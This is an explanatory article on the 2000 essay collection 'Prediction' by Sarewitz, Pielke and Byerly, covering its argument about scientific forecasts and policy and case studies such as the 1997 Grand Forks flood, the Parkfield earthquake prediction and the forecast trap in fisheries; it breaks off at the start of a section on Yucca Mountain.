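# Prediction: Science, Decision Making, and the Future of Nature (Sarewitz, Pielke and Byerly, 2000)

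## What the book is and what it argues

*Prediction: Science, Decision Making, and the Future of Nature* is a collection of essays about scientific forecasts of the natural world and their use in public decisions. Daniel Sarewitz, Roger Pielke Jr. and Radford Byerly Jr. edited it, and Island Press published it in April 2000. The editors argue that forecasts of events such as floods, earthquakes and climate change help people make good decisions less often than scientists and politicians assume. In their view, many good decisions do not depend on better predictions, and some decisions suffer while officials wait for them. They use "prediction" narrowly, to mean a statement that a particular event or state will occur at a given place and time.

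### The editors and the workshops

Two of the three editors had seen how Congress funds research while working on its staff. Sarewitz, who holds a doctorate in geology, worked on the staff of the House of Representatives from 1989 to 1993 and wrote speeches for George E. Brown Jr., chairman of its science committee, according to the Wilson Center's *Daniel Sarewitz*. Byerly, a physicist, was the committee's chief of staff under Brown until retiring in 1993, according to his obituary, the Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's *Rad Byerly*. When the book was published, Sarewitz was a senior research scholar at Columbia University and Pielke was a scientist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Boulder, Colorado, according to the publisher's flyer, Island Press' *Prediction* (2000).

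The book came out of a project called "Prediction in the Earth Sciences: Use and Misuse in Policy Making". Chapman (1999), the astronomer who wrote the asteroid chapter, describes it as a study that the National Science Foundation sponsored and that the Geological Society of America organised with Pielke's group in Boulder. The organisers' notices, *July 1997 Workshop* and *September 1998 Workshop*, place the first meeting in Boulder on 10–12 July 1997 and the second in Estes Park, Colorado, on 10–12 September 1998. Six of the future chapters were presented at Estes Park. For each one, the Center for Science and Technology Policy Research's *Agenda* (1998) scheduled a 20-minute presentation, three ten-minute responses and 40 minutes of group discussion. It also set aside part of the last morning for people who use forecasts in their work.

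The book applies to forecasting a complaint that Sarewitz also had about American science policy. In ASU News' *Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes celebrates 25 years* (2024), he recalls that when he and Michael Crow started their centre at Columbia, the policy was "entirely input driven", concerned with how much money went into institutions and not what it achieved. Crow wanted "outcomes" to be the key word in the centre's name. ASU Now's *ASU's Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes ranked in top 10* (2017) and the Flinn Foundation's *ASU gains science policy think tank* (2004) report that the centre was founded in 1999 and moved in 2004 to Arizona State University, where Crow had become president and where it is now the Consortium for Science, Policy & Outcomes.

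### The ten cases

In *Prediction*, Sarewitz, Pielke and Byerly (2000) open with an introduction and three framing chapters: their own on prediction in science and policy, one by the historian of science Naomi Oreskes on why earth scientists predict at all, and one by Thomas Stewart on uncertainty and judgment. Ten case studies follow.

- Weather (William Hooke and Pielke): why imperfect forecasts still have value for people with long practice in using them.
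- Floods (Stanley Changnon): flood forecasts and the national strategy for limiting flood damage.
- Asteroids and comets (Clark Chapman): a false alarm in March 1998 about an impact in 2028.
- Earthquakes (Joanne Nigg): an attempt at prediction near Parkfield, California.
- Beaches (Orrin Pilkey): models of how a beach will behave after engineers have rebuilt it with new sand.
- Mine water (Robert Moran): forecasts of water quality in the impact studies for mines.
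- Nuclear waste (Daniel Metlay): the movement of groundwater at a proposed disposal site.
- Oil and gas (Donald Gautier): appraisals of what remains underground, under the subtitle "diminishing reserves, increasing supplies".
- Acid rain (Charles Herrick): predictive models and the obstacles to getting useful information from them.
- Climate (Steve Rayner): prediction and the other approaches open to climate policy.

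The last five chapters cover alternatives to prediction, its place in society, its time scales, a framework for deciding when to rely on it, and the editors' conclusions.

### Two kinds of prediction

The book's argument starts from a distinction between two activities that are both called prediction. Sarewitz and Pielke (1999) draw this distinction in *Prediction in science and policy*, a paper with the same title as their chapter.

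Physicists make predictions to test laws. If the laws of gravity hold everywhere, an astronomer can use them to calculate the date of a future eclipse, and the laws pass a test when the eclipse occurs on that date. A pendulum has the same period whenever and wherever someone repeats the experiment under the same conditions. Sarewitz and Pielke suggest that "prediction" in this sense is another word for explanation.

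Earth scientists forecast floods or climate by building a numerical model of many interacting processes, or by looking for precursors (conditions that have tended to come before an event), to work out what will happen at a particular place and time. People already know that floods are likelier on flood plains than on hillsides. A prediction is meant to specify which flood plain will flood, on what day and to what extent. Often the general knowledge is enough to act on, since a town can keep houses off the flood plain without knowing the date of the next flood.

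The editors argue that forecasts of complex systems get their authority from the success of prediction in physics. Eclipse predictions, for example, have been tested successfully for centuries. Nobody had rigorously evaluated what forecasts of complex systems contribute to society, but people trusted them because prediction had become the mark of good science.

The distinction between the two is less sharp than this suggests. An eclipse table also gives a time and a place, and it is reliable because few bodies matter and astronomers have measured their motions well. Weather forecasters work on a system as complex as any in the book, but they find out within days whether they were right, so they have a track record of their own. The charge of borrowed authority is strongest against forecasters who have no such record.

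### Open systems and the complexity paradox

Oreskes supplies the philosophical support, which she sets out at length in a later essay, *The Role of Quantitative Models in Science*. A scientist who tests a hypothesis reasons that if it is true, a certain observation must follow. This inference is safe only in a closed system, one in which the scientist has specified every factor that matters. Nature, unlike arithmetic, is never closed, so every test relies on auxiliary assumptions. Her example is stellar parallax, the apparent shift of a star as the earth moves round the sun. After Copernicus proposed that the earth moves, astronomers looked for this shift and found none, and many rejected his theory. The theory was right, but they had wrongly assumed that the stars were near enough for their instruments to detect the shift.

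Oreskes argues that models of natural systems are open in at least three ways. The modeller may have framed the problem badly or left out something important. The equations may only approximate the real process. The input values may also represent the real quantities poorly, as when a hydrologist has to choose a value for how easily water passes through rock.

Adding the factors a model lacks makes it more realistic, but also makes it harder to know whether a test of the model means anything. Oreskes calls this the complexity paradox. Each new factor brings its own measurements and links to other factors, all of which need checking. She cites a 1973 analysis of models that trace radioactive substances through ecosystems. As the number of variables rose, the bias from any single variable fell, but measurement errors accumulated and the result became more uncertain. People may still trust a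 more complex model more, because it looks more like the world.

A good fit to past data does not guarantee good forecasts. Sarewitz and Pielke quote an earlier paper by Oreskes and two colleagues, which gives two main reasons. An error in the inputs can be too small to notice over the years on record but grow large over a longer span, and the system itself may change in ways nobody anticipated.

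By this standard the astronomer's model of the solar system is also open, and Oreskes says an open model need not be a bad one. Openness alone doesn't show that a forecast will fail, but it means that the evidence for trusting the forecast has to come from the forecaster's record rather than the model's fit. She argues that successful prediction has mostly come in short, repetitive systems with few measurable variables, and usually after scientists had corrected earlier failures. Scientists forecasting centuries ahead have no chance to make such corrections. She wants modellers to use their output for "what if" scenarios, including worst and best cases, and to give up long-range predictions of a single outcome.

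### Who gains from the promise of prediction

The United States was spending billions of dollars a year on predictive environmental research in the late 1990s. Sarewitz and Pielke attribute the demand for this research to its benefits for both scientists and politicians. Scientists receive funding. Politicians face less risk, because they can hope a forecast will settle by calculation a dispute that is really about values and interests, and because they can point to the research as action while they put off a hard decision until the results arrive. Both groups benefit before the research improves policy, if it ever does. *Prediction in the Earth sciences and environmental policy making* (Pielke, Sarewitz and colleagues, 1999), an article for earth scientists, adds that officials must deliver public benefit at low cost, and that prediction seems to offer a way to do it.

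This is an inference from the interests of the two sides. Sarewitz and Pielke say the arrangement operates in climate change, nuclear waste and natural hazards, but they do not show that any particular decision would have come sooner without the research. Delay is also not always evasion, since waiting makes sense when the information will arrive in time and could change the choice. Judging whether it will requires knowing the details of the case.

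### Six concerns

The 1999 paper turns all this into six concerns for anyone deciding whether predictive research is likely to help.

1. The phenomenon may not be predictable on a scale of time or place that is of use to anyone. Early optimism about earthquakes wore away over several decades of failure.
2. People may not need an accurate prediction in order to respond well. Good planning can reduce hurricane damage without better forecasts.
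3. Officials may defer action that they could take now, because they are waiting for a forecast that may not come in time or because its uncertainties have become a political weapon. The authors' example is the cutting of greenhouse gas emissions.
4. Interested parties may manipulate or misuse the prediction. Outsiders cannot easily see a model's limits, and in disputes over mines and beaches powerful interests may influence its assumptions.
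5. Predictive research draws money and talent away from monitoring, assessment and scenario-building. Officials who lack data on present trends are less able to adjust a policy as they go.
6. Scientific success may not be policy success. Climate modellers learned a great deal in the decade before 1999, while the controversy over what to do probably grew.

Most of the book's argument depends on the claim that people can act well without an accurate forecast. Better science might eventually remove the worry that a phenomenon is unpredictable, but it could not refute this claim.

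The argument also has a limit, which Sarewitz and Pielke partly concede, because anyone who chooses a policy is already predicting what it will do. They also acknowledge that short-term forecasts of floods and hurricanes help emergency managers. William Ascher, a political scientist who sat on the closing panel at Estes Park, later made a stronger case for forecasting. In *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making* (2005), he calls it essential under any approach to management and wants research on making forecasts useful as well as accurate. The two positions are closer than they look, because a town that keeps houses off the flood plain can do so without knowing the date of the next flood, but it still relies on an estimate of how far the water may reach, and that estimate can be wrong too.

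### The prediction process

The editors propose treating prediction as a process instead of judging it as a finished product, as the title of their magazine article *Prediction: A process, not a product* suggests (Sarewitz, Pielke and Byerly, 1999). *Best Practices in Prediction for Decision-Making* (Pielke and Conant, 2003) gives the book's definition of that process, which consists of research, communication and choice. Research covers the science, the observations, the forecasters' judgment and the way their organisations work. Communication covers both sending and receiving the forecast. Choice covers what people do with the forecast when they make a decision. All three go on at the same time and affect one another, so scientists don't finish their work before the other activities begin. The process has worked if the decision turns out well.

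The asteroid case shows how the process can fail even where the physics is highly dependable. Chapman (1999), in *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard*, a longer draft of his chapter, reconstructs the alarm. On 11 March 1998 Brian Marsden, who ran the international clearing house for asteroid data, announced that an asteroid about a mile wide, 1997 XF11, would pass some 46,000 kilometres from the earth in October 2028. He told the press that a collision was "not entirely out of the question". Other astronomers used his figures to calculate a chance of at least one in a thousand, and the story was reported around the world. A day later the chance was put at zero. The press credited newly found observations from 1990, but Chapman points out that the data available by early February had already ruled out an impact. Nobody had done the calculation, and Marsden had not asked a colleague to check his.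 Chapman expected officials to spend their time dealing with predictions rather than impacts, because asteroids of that size strike perhaps once in a hundred thousand years and false alarms will be far more frequent.

Decision makers can also fail to use sound research. Pielke and Conant describe a 1981 report warning that zebra mussels, an exotic species, could spread into the Great Lakes. Regulators did not act on it because they had little experience with ecological forecasts, and the mussels came to cost between 20 and 100 million dollars a year. Poor communication can lead people to rely too heavily on a forecast. Pielke and Conant quote an account from Brazil in which scientists probably forecast drought better than the local rain prophets do. According to the account, people know from tradition how far to trust the prophets but not the scientists, so they take great risks on a scientific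 forecast and then turn against the forecasters when it fails.

A forecast's accuracy thus doesn't determine whether it leads to good decisions. On the Red River in 1997, a flood forecast of ordinary accuracy contributed to bad decisions, while at Parkfield a prediction effort without demonstrated success left local officials better prepared. Judging forecasts by the decisions they inform is difficult, however, because decisions are much harder to score. Forecasters can measure skill, meaning how much better a forecast does than a simple rule such as assuming the historical average. No comparable measure exists for decisions, and Pielke and Conant admit that nobody can know what the towns on the Red River would have done had they understood the forecast's uncertainty.

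### Reception

The book drew modest attention. A short Book News notice described it as a survey of "advances in prediction science", which is nearly the opposite of the editors' emphasis. Korfmacher, Gossard and colleagues (2002) covered it with two other books in *Book Reviews*, published in *Society & Natural Resources*. The citation database Scopus lists 47 citations of Sarewitz and Pielke's 1999 paper.

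Scientists who study how landscapes form had met the same problems in their own work. In *When Models Meet Managers*, Wilcock, Schmidt, Wolman and colleagues called the book a "useful recent compilation" and added five cases from their field. In one, a volcano above Quito stirred in 1998 and officials asked for maps of where mudflows might run. The modellers supplied nested zones to show the range of possibilities, but the officials wanted definite boundaries. Local scientists then redrew the maps without a model, because the terrain data had missed a new motorway embankment. Wilcock and colleagues advise managers to look for actions that do not depend on exact predictions, or for alternatives to modelling such as monitoring, which is close to what the book's editors had recommended. The editors' concluding chapter, *Decision Making and the Future of Nature*, appeared again in 2018 in a volume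 that Sarewitz edited with Crow (Pielke, Sarewitz and Byerly, 2018).

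## Forecasts that misled their users: the Red River flood, beaches and mines

In April 1997 the Red River of the North flooded Grand Forks, North Dakota, and East Grand Forks, Minnesota. The National Weather Service had forecast a record flood there seven weeks earlier. Local officials had prepared for the forecast level, which was about five feet too low.

### The flood at Grand Forks

Many areas had more than 100 inches of snow that winter, and up to ten inches of water lay frozen on the ground when the thaw began, according to the National Weather Service's *Event Overview*. On 27 February the agency issued an outlook, a long-range estimate of the spring peak. It expected the river to crest at 47.5 feet if no more rain or snow fell, and at 49 feet if a normal amount did. The record was 48.8 feet, set in 1979.

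The levees could protect the city to 52 feet, according to FEMA's fact sheet *1997 Grand Forks Flood By The Numbers* (2022). That includes 49 feet of levee and three feet of freeboard, the margin engineers add for safety. MPR News' *Flood forecasting is a complicated business* (2009) gives a height of a little over 51 feet.

The Army Corps of Engineers used the early outlook to obtain $8 million for flood-fighting, according to *Service Delivery*, part of the National Weather Service's survey of its own performance. But forecasters then kept their forecast peak at 49 feet for more than six weeks. On 3 April their river model indicated a lower peak, but they were reluctant to reduce the figure. After a blizzard on 5 and 6 April added the equivalent of two to three inches of water, they continued to cite 49 feet while they worked out its effect. The National Weather Service's day-by-day record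 shows how late the higher figures came.

| Date in 1997 | River level (feet) | Expected crest (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | – | 49.0 |
| 14 April | 43.7 | 50.0 |
| 17 April, midday | 49.6 | 50.0–50.5 |
| 17 April, evening | 50.9 | 51.5–52.0 |
| 18 April, morning | 52.0 | 53.0 |
| 18 April, evening | 52.6 | 54.0 |

On 16 April the Corps had told its construction staff to raise the levees to 54 feet, but there was too little time. The levees failed at river levels between 51.6 and 53 feet, and the river crested at 54.35 feet on 22 April. About 90% of the 52,500 people in Grand Forks left, and the flood damaged 83% of the city's homes. The National Weather Service's *Executive Summary* puts the damage around the two cities at $3.6 billion, out of about $4 billion along the American part of the river. Pielke and Conant give a lower figure for the two cities, up to $2 billion. The *Executive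 Summary* attributes no deaths directly to the flooding.

### How officials read the forecast

The 49-foot figure was roughly a median, since the river equalled or exceeded the higher of the two forecast figures in six of twelve outlooks for East Grand Forks between 1980 and 1997. Few people understood it that way when Pielke interviewed local decision makers in May 1997. Oceanography in the 21st Century's *El Niño Policy Issues*, a textbook page, quotes his findings. Some had taken 47.5 and 49 feet as the lowest and highest levels possible. Others had taken 49 feet as an exact value or as an upper limit, as the *Grand Forks Herald* did on 8 April when it wrote of a "maximum 49-foot crest". Those who allowed for error estimated it at one to six feet.

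The Weather Service's survey team found that repetition had made the number seem more certain than it was. The number was also reassuring because it was only 0.2 feet above the 1979 flood, which the city had survived, and high water in 1996 had not damaged the city. Morss (2008), in *The use of predictions in flood decision making*, compared Grand Forks with floods in Colorado and California and found that earlier floods had affected how decision makers used the forecasts in all three places. When the forecasts at Grand Forks finally rose, they rose by a foot or less at a time. Each time, crews prepared to add "just one more foot", until it was too late to pull back and save critical buildings or higher neighbourhoods.

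Accounts differ on how open the forecasters were about the uncertainty. The survey team says that staff generally qualified their figures. *The weatherman is not a moron* (Curry, 2012) quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who writes that the agency "explicitly avoided" communicating the uncertainty and that forecasters later told researchers they had feared losing public confidence. Both accounts could be true if staff qualified the figures only in words. The outlook gave no number for its likely error, so nobody could compare that error with the three feet between the expected crest and the top of the levees.

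### How unusual the error was

Most of the error came from converting the flow of water into a height. Forecasters do this with a rating curve, a graph of past measurements of flow and height. On 14 April they expected a flow of 110,000 cubic feet per second, well above the 1979 record of 82,000, so their software extended the curve beyond what hydrologists had measured there. On a river as flat as this one, the level can keep rising after the flow begins to fall. The National Weather Service's *Forecasting Methodology* breaks down about 3.8 feet of error. This looping effect accounts for 2.0 feet, the bridges between the cities for 0.8, an early peak in the flow that the model missed for 0.4, and unexplained causes for 0.6. The curve had fitted past measurements well but failed at the first flood outside its range, as one would expect from Oreskes's argument about open systems.

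Pielke and Conant argue that the miss was nevertheless ordinary. They draw on Pielke's 1999 study of the flood, which found that forecasts for Grand Forks from 1982 to 1996 had missed by an average of 10% of the predicted crest. For the predicted crest of 49 feet, that would be 4.9 feet, and the actual miss was 5.35 feet.

The agency's table of past outlooks supports this only in part. The average miss for East Grand Forks over the same years was 3.6 feet, or 9%. In the two largest misses, in 1985 and 1994, the river stayed about nine feet below the forecast. Before 1997, it had risen more than three feet above an outlook only once, by 4.3 feet in 1989. The size of the 1997 error was therefore within the usual range, but it was the largest underestimate in the table, and underestimates are the dangerous kind of error.

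Officials could have used the average error to estimate the chance that the water would top the levees. If forecast errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero, with an average size of 4.9 feet, the standard deviation is 4.9 × √(π/2), or about 6.1 feet. For the water to rise above the levees at 52 feet, the forecast had to be more than three feet too low. That is 0.49 standard deviations, and the chance of it is about 31%. Silver's estimate was about 35%. Using the 3.6-foot average from the agency's table instead lowers the 31% to 25%, while keeping the 4.9-foot average but putting the levees at 51 feet raises it to 37%. Counting past errors suggests about 9%, since one of the eleven outlooks before 1997 had been more than three feet too low, though that is very few cases. None of these estimates is close to the zero that people assumed if they took 49 feet as a ceiling.

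### The cost-loss rule

Whether a 31% chance of a flood justifies protective action depends on the cost of the action, C, and the loss it would prevent, L. A town that protects itself pays C whether or not the flood comes, while a town that does nothing has an expected loss of p × L, where p is the probability of the flood. Protection is the cheaper choice when C is less than p × L, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L. Forecasters and economists call this the cost-loss rule.

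With p at 31% and L at $3.6 billion, any measure that reliably prevented the loss was worth up to about $1.1 billion. With Pielke and Conant's loss figure of $2 billion, it was worth up to about $600 million. For comparison, MPR News reports that governments spent about $400 million on stronger defences after the flood. Nobody could have built those in seven weeks, and emergency levees are worth less because they can give way. But even with a 9% chance of overtopping and levees that held only half the time, the rule would have justified spending up to about $160 million to prevent a $3.6 billion loss.

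Under the rule, a dollar lost in a catastrophe counts the same as any other dollar, but a town that could not recover from a flood has reason to act at a lower probability than C/L. The calculation is also easier in hindsight, since officials in February did not know how large L would be. They could still have seen that it would far exceed the cost of more sandbags and clay.

### Skill and everyday weather

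The Grand Forks record is enough to calculate the outlooks' skill, meaning their improvement over a simple rule. One measure is 1 minus the ratio of the forecast's average error to the rule's average error. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast only as accurate as the rule scores 0.

A simple rule would predict a crest of 36.9 feet every year, the average of the ten crests from 1982 to 1996. For those ten years the rule misses by 4.0 feet on average and the outlooks by 3.6, so the outlooks' skill relative to the rule was only about 0.1. (The comparison slightly favors the rule, because nobody knew the ten-year average in advance.) In 1997 the rule would have missed by 17.5 feet and the outlook missed by 5.35, a skill of about 0.7. The outlook was therefore much better than the rule in the year it contributed to a disaster, but its error mattered because the top of the levees was between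 the predicted and actual crests.

Everyday weather forecasts have errors too, but people cope with them well. Pielke and Conant report that in 2000 the average error in the maximum temperature was a little over 4.5°F for forecasts made three days ahead and over 6.5°F for those made seven days ahead. The Weather Service issues more than ten million predictions a year, so most people have learned by trial and error roughly how far to trust each kind of forecast.

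Users can learn to correct a biased forecast. According to Silver, when the Weather Channel gave a 20% chance of rain, it used to rain only about 5% of the time, and a regular viewer had hundreds of chances to notice. But people still misunderstand some familiar forecasts. Pielke and Conant cite a 1980 study in which people did not know whether a 70% chance of rain referred to each point in the area or to the share of the area that would get wet. People in Grand Forks had far less experience to learn from, with at most one spring peak a year and none in living memory above 49 feet.

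### Would a better forecast have helped?

MPR News' *Lessons from the flood* (2007) reports that Lynn Stauss, the mayor of East Grand Forks during the flood, thought residents would have been better prepared if the forecast had been more precise or had stressed its uncertainty. Silver agrees on the second point, since the city could have reinforced its flood walls with sandbags. This is a serious objection to reading the case as proof that better forecasts do not matter. An accurate forecast of 54 feet in February would have given crews seven weeks to raise the levees instead of two days.

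Pielke accepts part of the objection. He recommended that the Weather Service learn the size of its own errors and communicate them. He also wanted local officials to become more "forecast-independent", so that an error would do less harm. The two remedies work together, because a town cannot judge how large a safety margin it needs without some idea of how wrong the forecast may be. Todhunter (2011), in *Caveant admonitus*, likewise found that forecasters and officials had both planned for what they thought most likely and neglected the worst case.

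The agency could have used its own records to give a rough idea of how likely the river was to exceed an outlook. Its survey team recommended estimating that chance for each outlook from past outlooks, and expanding nationwide a probabilistic system the agency was then testing in Des Moines. The team was less sure what users wanted. Some asked for a single best estimate, some for a full set of probabilities, and some for a range, though those who wanted a range said they would use only its highest figure.

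The Weather Service changed a good deal. By 2009 its forecasters took the looping effect into account and ran their model with the spring weather of each year since 1949. This gave them 57 possible crests for 2009, compared with two under the old method. The agency also installed 20 more gauges, added the bridges to its model and began telephoning emergency managers directly.

People still misread the forecasts after the agency began giving probabilities. The Star Tribune (2013) reported that, after heavy snow in March, the agency saw a 50% chance of the river exceeding 38 feet at Fargo, upstream of Grand Forks, so a lower crest was just as likely. Gunderson (2013), in *Myriad factors led to off-base Fargo-Moorhead flood predictions*, describes that spring's outlook as a prediction of 38 to 42 feet and the flood as perhaps one of the most over-predicted. The account does not mention that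 forecasters had given even odds of a crest below that range. Hoss (2013), in *Uncertainty in River Forecasts and Implications for Emergency Management*, also found that the agency's daily river forecasts still gave a single expected level for each of the next four days. These forecasts could be wrong by several feet and tended to be too low, increasingly so for the later days.

### Beaches and mines

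The forecasters at Grand Forks had nothing to gain from a low forecast, but Pilkey's chapter on beaches and Moran's on mine water concern forecasts whose sponsors may have a stake in the result. A town that wants new sand on its beach has to show that the sand will last long enough to justify the cost, and a company that wants to open a mine has to show that it will not pollute nearby water. The party seeking approval often supplies the model or pays for it, which is why Sarewitz and Pielke worry about manipulation.

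The cost-loss rule helps show why this matters even when everyone is honest. Suppose treating a mine's water costs a tenth as much as the damage pollution would do. Treatment is worthwhile for society when the chance of pollution is above 10%. If the company would pay for only a quarter of the damage, treatment is worthwhile for the company only when the chance is above 40%. Between 10% and 40%, the company and the people downstream can accept the same forecast and still want opposite decisions. The company also gains from any assumption that lowers the forecast chance of pollution.

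A model can be right even if its sponsor has an interest in the result. Mining companies know their own rock better than anyone, and a regulator who ignored their data would make worse forecasts. Testing the models requires comparing predictions with results over many projects, as the Weather Service's table does for twelve outlooks. This takes longer for mines than for floods, because a river crests within weeks of the forecast, while pollution from a mine may appear long after the company has its permit. Without such a comparison, the permit should depend less on the forecast and more on arrangements that work if the forecast is wrong, such as monitoring and money set aside for treatment.

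### The forecast trap

People at Grand Forks misread a flood forecast, and people with a stake in a mine may slant a forecast about it. But accuracy can fail to help even when a manager reads the forecast correctly, has no stake in it and calculates the best response. The ecologist Carl Boettiger showed this in *The Forecast Trap* (2022) using simulated fisheries, where he knows the true behaviour of the fish and can replay the same situation under different models.

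In the simpler of Boettiger's two examples, a manager sets a catch limit each year for one species and wants the largest long-term harvest. The manager has two models, and model 2 forecasts next year's stock much more accurately than model 1. For each model, Boettiger computes the catch policy that would be optimal if that model were true. The policy from model 2 leads to overfishing, with fewer fish and lower profits. The policy from model 1 is almost identical to the best one possible.

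This is because a model has to get the amount of growth right to forecast the stock, but to choose a catch, the manager mainly needs to know the stock size at which the population grows fastest. Holding the stock there and harvesting the growth gives the largest sustained catch. (The best size shifts somewhat if the manager values present income above future income.) A model that doubled the true growth at every stock size would forecast badly every year, but its growth curve would still peak at the right stock size. Model 1's error is similarly harmless for choosing a catch. Model 2 follows the true growth curve closely but peaks at too small a stock, so the manager fishes the population down to that level.

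The manager cannot detect the mistake from the forecasts. Model 2 predicts a small stock and modest harvests under the policy based on it, and that is what happens. Each year's data match its predictions, so the manager concludes that the fishery can do no better.

In Boettiger's example, a manager does worse by learning from new data than by ignoring it. The manager starts out 99% confident in model 1 and updates on each year's results. After one round, the manager is nearly certain of model 2, and the fishery ends up worth 58% less than under model 1 alone. With 42 candidate models, the loss is still 32%.

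His other example, which is closer to real management, involves striped bass, cormorants and the herring that both eat. The manager cannot count the herring. Managing with the model that forecasts better achieves only 38% of the best possible result, while managing with a cruder model that is wrong about both bass and cormorants comes close to it.

Boettiger built these simulations to show that the trap exists, and he says they cannot establish how common it is. More accurate models will often lead to better policies, and a manager whose candidate models included the true one would escape the trap, given enough data. He expects the trap to be more likely where systems are complex, partly unobserved and hard to adjust, as in much of conservation.

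He suggests that the manager consider a wider set of models, or look for a policy that does acceptably under all of them. The manager could also try something that no model recommends, such as cutting the catch for a few years to let the stock grow to a size that would reveal model 2's errors. Or the manager could follow a simple rule without a forecast, raising the catch slightly when the stock has grown and lowering it slightly when it has not. This rule works across a wide range of growth curves, though it is not optimal.

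## Long-range prediction programmes: earthquakes, nuclear waste, acid rain and climate

Four of the book's other cases concern research programmes that made forecasts years, decades or many thousands of years ahead. The Weather Service could check its flood outlooks every spring, but officials had to decide how much to rely on these longer-range forecasts long before anyone could know how good they were.

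### The Parkfield forecast

Parkfield is a small settlement on the San Andreas fault in central California. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, at intervals of 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years. In *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment* (1985), Bakun and Lindh of the US Geological Survey (USGS) forecast that the next would come before 1993. They gave the date as 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, with 95% confidence.

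In Bakun and Lindh's model, stress on the fault builds up at a constant rate, the fault slips when the stress reaches a fixed limit, and every earthquake releases the same amount of stress. Movement builds up at 2.8 centimetres a year and each earthquake releases 60 centimetres of it, so one should occur about every 21 years. The model allowed an earthquake to come early but never late. The 1934 earthquake came a decade early, and Bakun and Lindh suggested that a smaller shock 55 hours before had set it off. They left it out when they fitted a line to the dates. The other five dates were close to the line, which is why the range was so narrow.

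A national council of experts approved the Parkfield earthquake forecast, and its Californian counterpart later did too. It was the first earthquake prediction to win such approval, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (Michael and Langbein, 1993). California and the USGS each contributed $1 million to begin installing instruments meant to record the earthquake and, if possible, allow a warning shortly before it, but the earthquake had not occurred by the end of 1992.

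Leaving out 1934 made a large difference. With it included, the five intervals average 21.9 years, with a standard deviation of about 7.2. If they are a sample from a normal distribution, the 95% range for the next interval is 21.9 ± 2.78 × 7.2 × √(1 + 1/5), or about 22 years either way. That would have put the next earthquake anywhere between 1966 and 2010, a range too wide to justify installing instruments quickly. The council's own working group made a related criticism in USGS's *Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond* (1994), concluding that the forecast should have included the probability that the model was wrong. By then most estimates of the chance of an earthquake were around 10% a year.

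A magnitude 6.0 earthquake finally struck on 28 September 2004. *Comparison with the forecast*, by the California Integrated Seismic Network (CISN), reports that it broke the same stretch of fault as its predecessors. But it ran from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction from the previous three, and had no magnitude 5 foreshock like the ones 17 minutes before the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes. CISN counts the place and size as successes and says the timing "clearly failed". Jackson and Kagan (2006), in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes*, give the prediction less credit, because an earthquake fitting the general description was reasonably likely to occur by chance. The date was also unremarkable, since at 10% a year from the start of 1993, the chance of no such earthquake before September 2004 was about 29%.

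The instruments recorded the earthquake in unprecedented detail but showed no obvious warning signs. *Implications for prediction and hazard assessment from the 2004 Parkfield earthquake* (Bakun, Aagaard and colleagues, 2005) concluded that reliable short-term prediction was still not achievable. Bakun, who had co-written the 1985 forecast, and his colleagues now recommended that scientists work on predicting where and how strongly the ground will shake.

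### What the programme achieved

Pielke and Conant count Parkfield as a success anyway, citing Nigg's chapter. The programme brought seismologists together with local officials and emergency managers, who communicated and prepared better as a result. It also drew attention to alternatives to prediction, such as buildings designed to withstand any earthquake in the region.

The working group's evaluation supports the point about cooperation. On 20 October 1992 a magnitude 4.7 earthquake triggered the highest alert level, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within 72 hours. The USGS alerted the state emergency office 24 minutes after the shock, and the office broadcast the alert to local governments eight minutes later. The expected earthquake did not follow, and the press reported the end of the alert. A second top-level alert in November 1993 also passed without the earthquake.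 These two alerts are weak evidence against the 37% figure, because even if it were correct, the earthquake would fail to follow either alert about 40% of the time. California wrote a statewide plan for responding to earthquake predictions, and the programme contributed to a similar plan for Los Angeles.

The point about sound building has less support. The working group lists eight benefits for public policy, including a brochure, press statements and a law to fund the instruments, but no change in how people build. The response plans also depend on scientists being able to issue a useful prediction. Sarewitz and Pielke say that engineering, land-use planning and emergency management had already reduced earthquake losses without prediction, so builders did not need Parkfield to learn that such measures work. The forecast may have helped mainly by setting a deadline, which gave agencies a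 reason to spend money and practise together.

### Earthquake forecasting in 2026

Scientists still cannot predict earthquakes in the book's sense. USGS's *Can you predict earthquakes?* states that nobody has ever predicted a major one and that the agency does not expect to know how in the foreseeable future. Seismologists can estimate probabilities, and their short-term estimates have improved. Many of their models use the fact that each earthquake temporarily raises the chance of others nearby.

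*Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California*, a 2026 study led from the University of Bristol, is the largest test so far. Twenty-seven models automatically issued more than 50,000 next-day forecasts from 2007 to 2018, which the researchers compared with 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or above. About 95% of the models were consistent with the earthquakes' magnitudes and two-thirds with their locations, but only a quarter with their number. Newer models generally did better. In *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts*, Serafini, Bayona and colleagues (2026) found that a more recent model outperformed the earlier ones in most periods, though not always during swarms, when many small earthquakes occur without one dominant shock.

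Machine learning has made the models easier to apply across regions. *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models* (2026) describes a single model for southern California that performs as well as standard models tuned separately for each region. Its average forecasts follow the fault network well, but the exact location of the next day's earthquakes is still hard to predict.

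California uses a scenario to plan for the largest earthquakes. *When will the 'Big One' hit California?* (Craig, 2026) describes a magnitude 7.8 earthquake that the USGS modelled in 2008. It would rupture the San Andreas fault for nearly 200 miles, kill about 2,000 people, injure 50,000 and cause about $200 billion in damage. Planners can use the scenario to find weak buildings and pipelines without knowing when the earthquake will happen. This is the kind of "what if" modelling that Oreskes recommends.

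### Groundwater at Yucca Mountain

Scientists could not test their forecast for Yucca Mountain, Nevada, by waiting for the outcome. In 1987 Congress made the site the only candidate for a national store of highly radioactive waste. The waste would lie in tunnels about 300 metres underground and roughly as far above the water table. For the waste to harm anyone, water would have to seep down from the surface, corrode the containers, dissolve the waste and carry it to wells many kilometres away. The forecast therefore depended heavily on how much water moved through the rock, and how fast.

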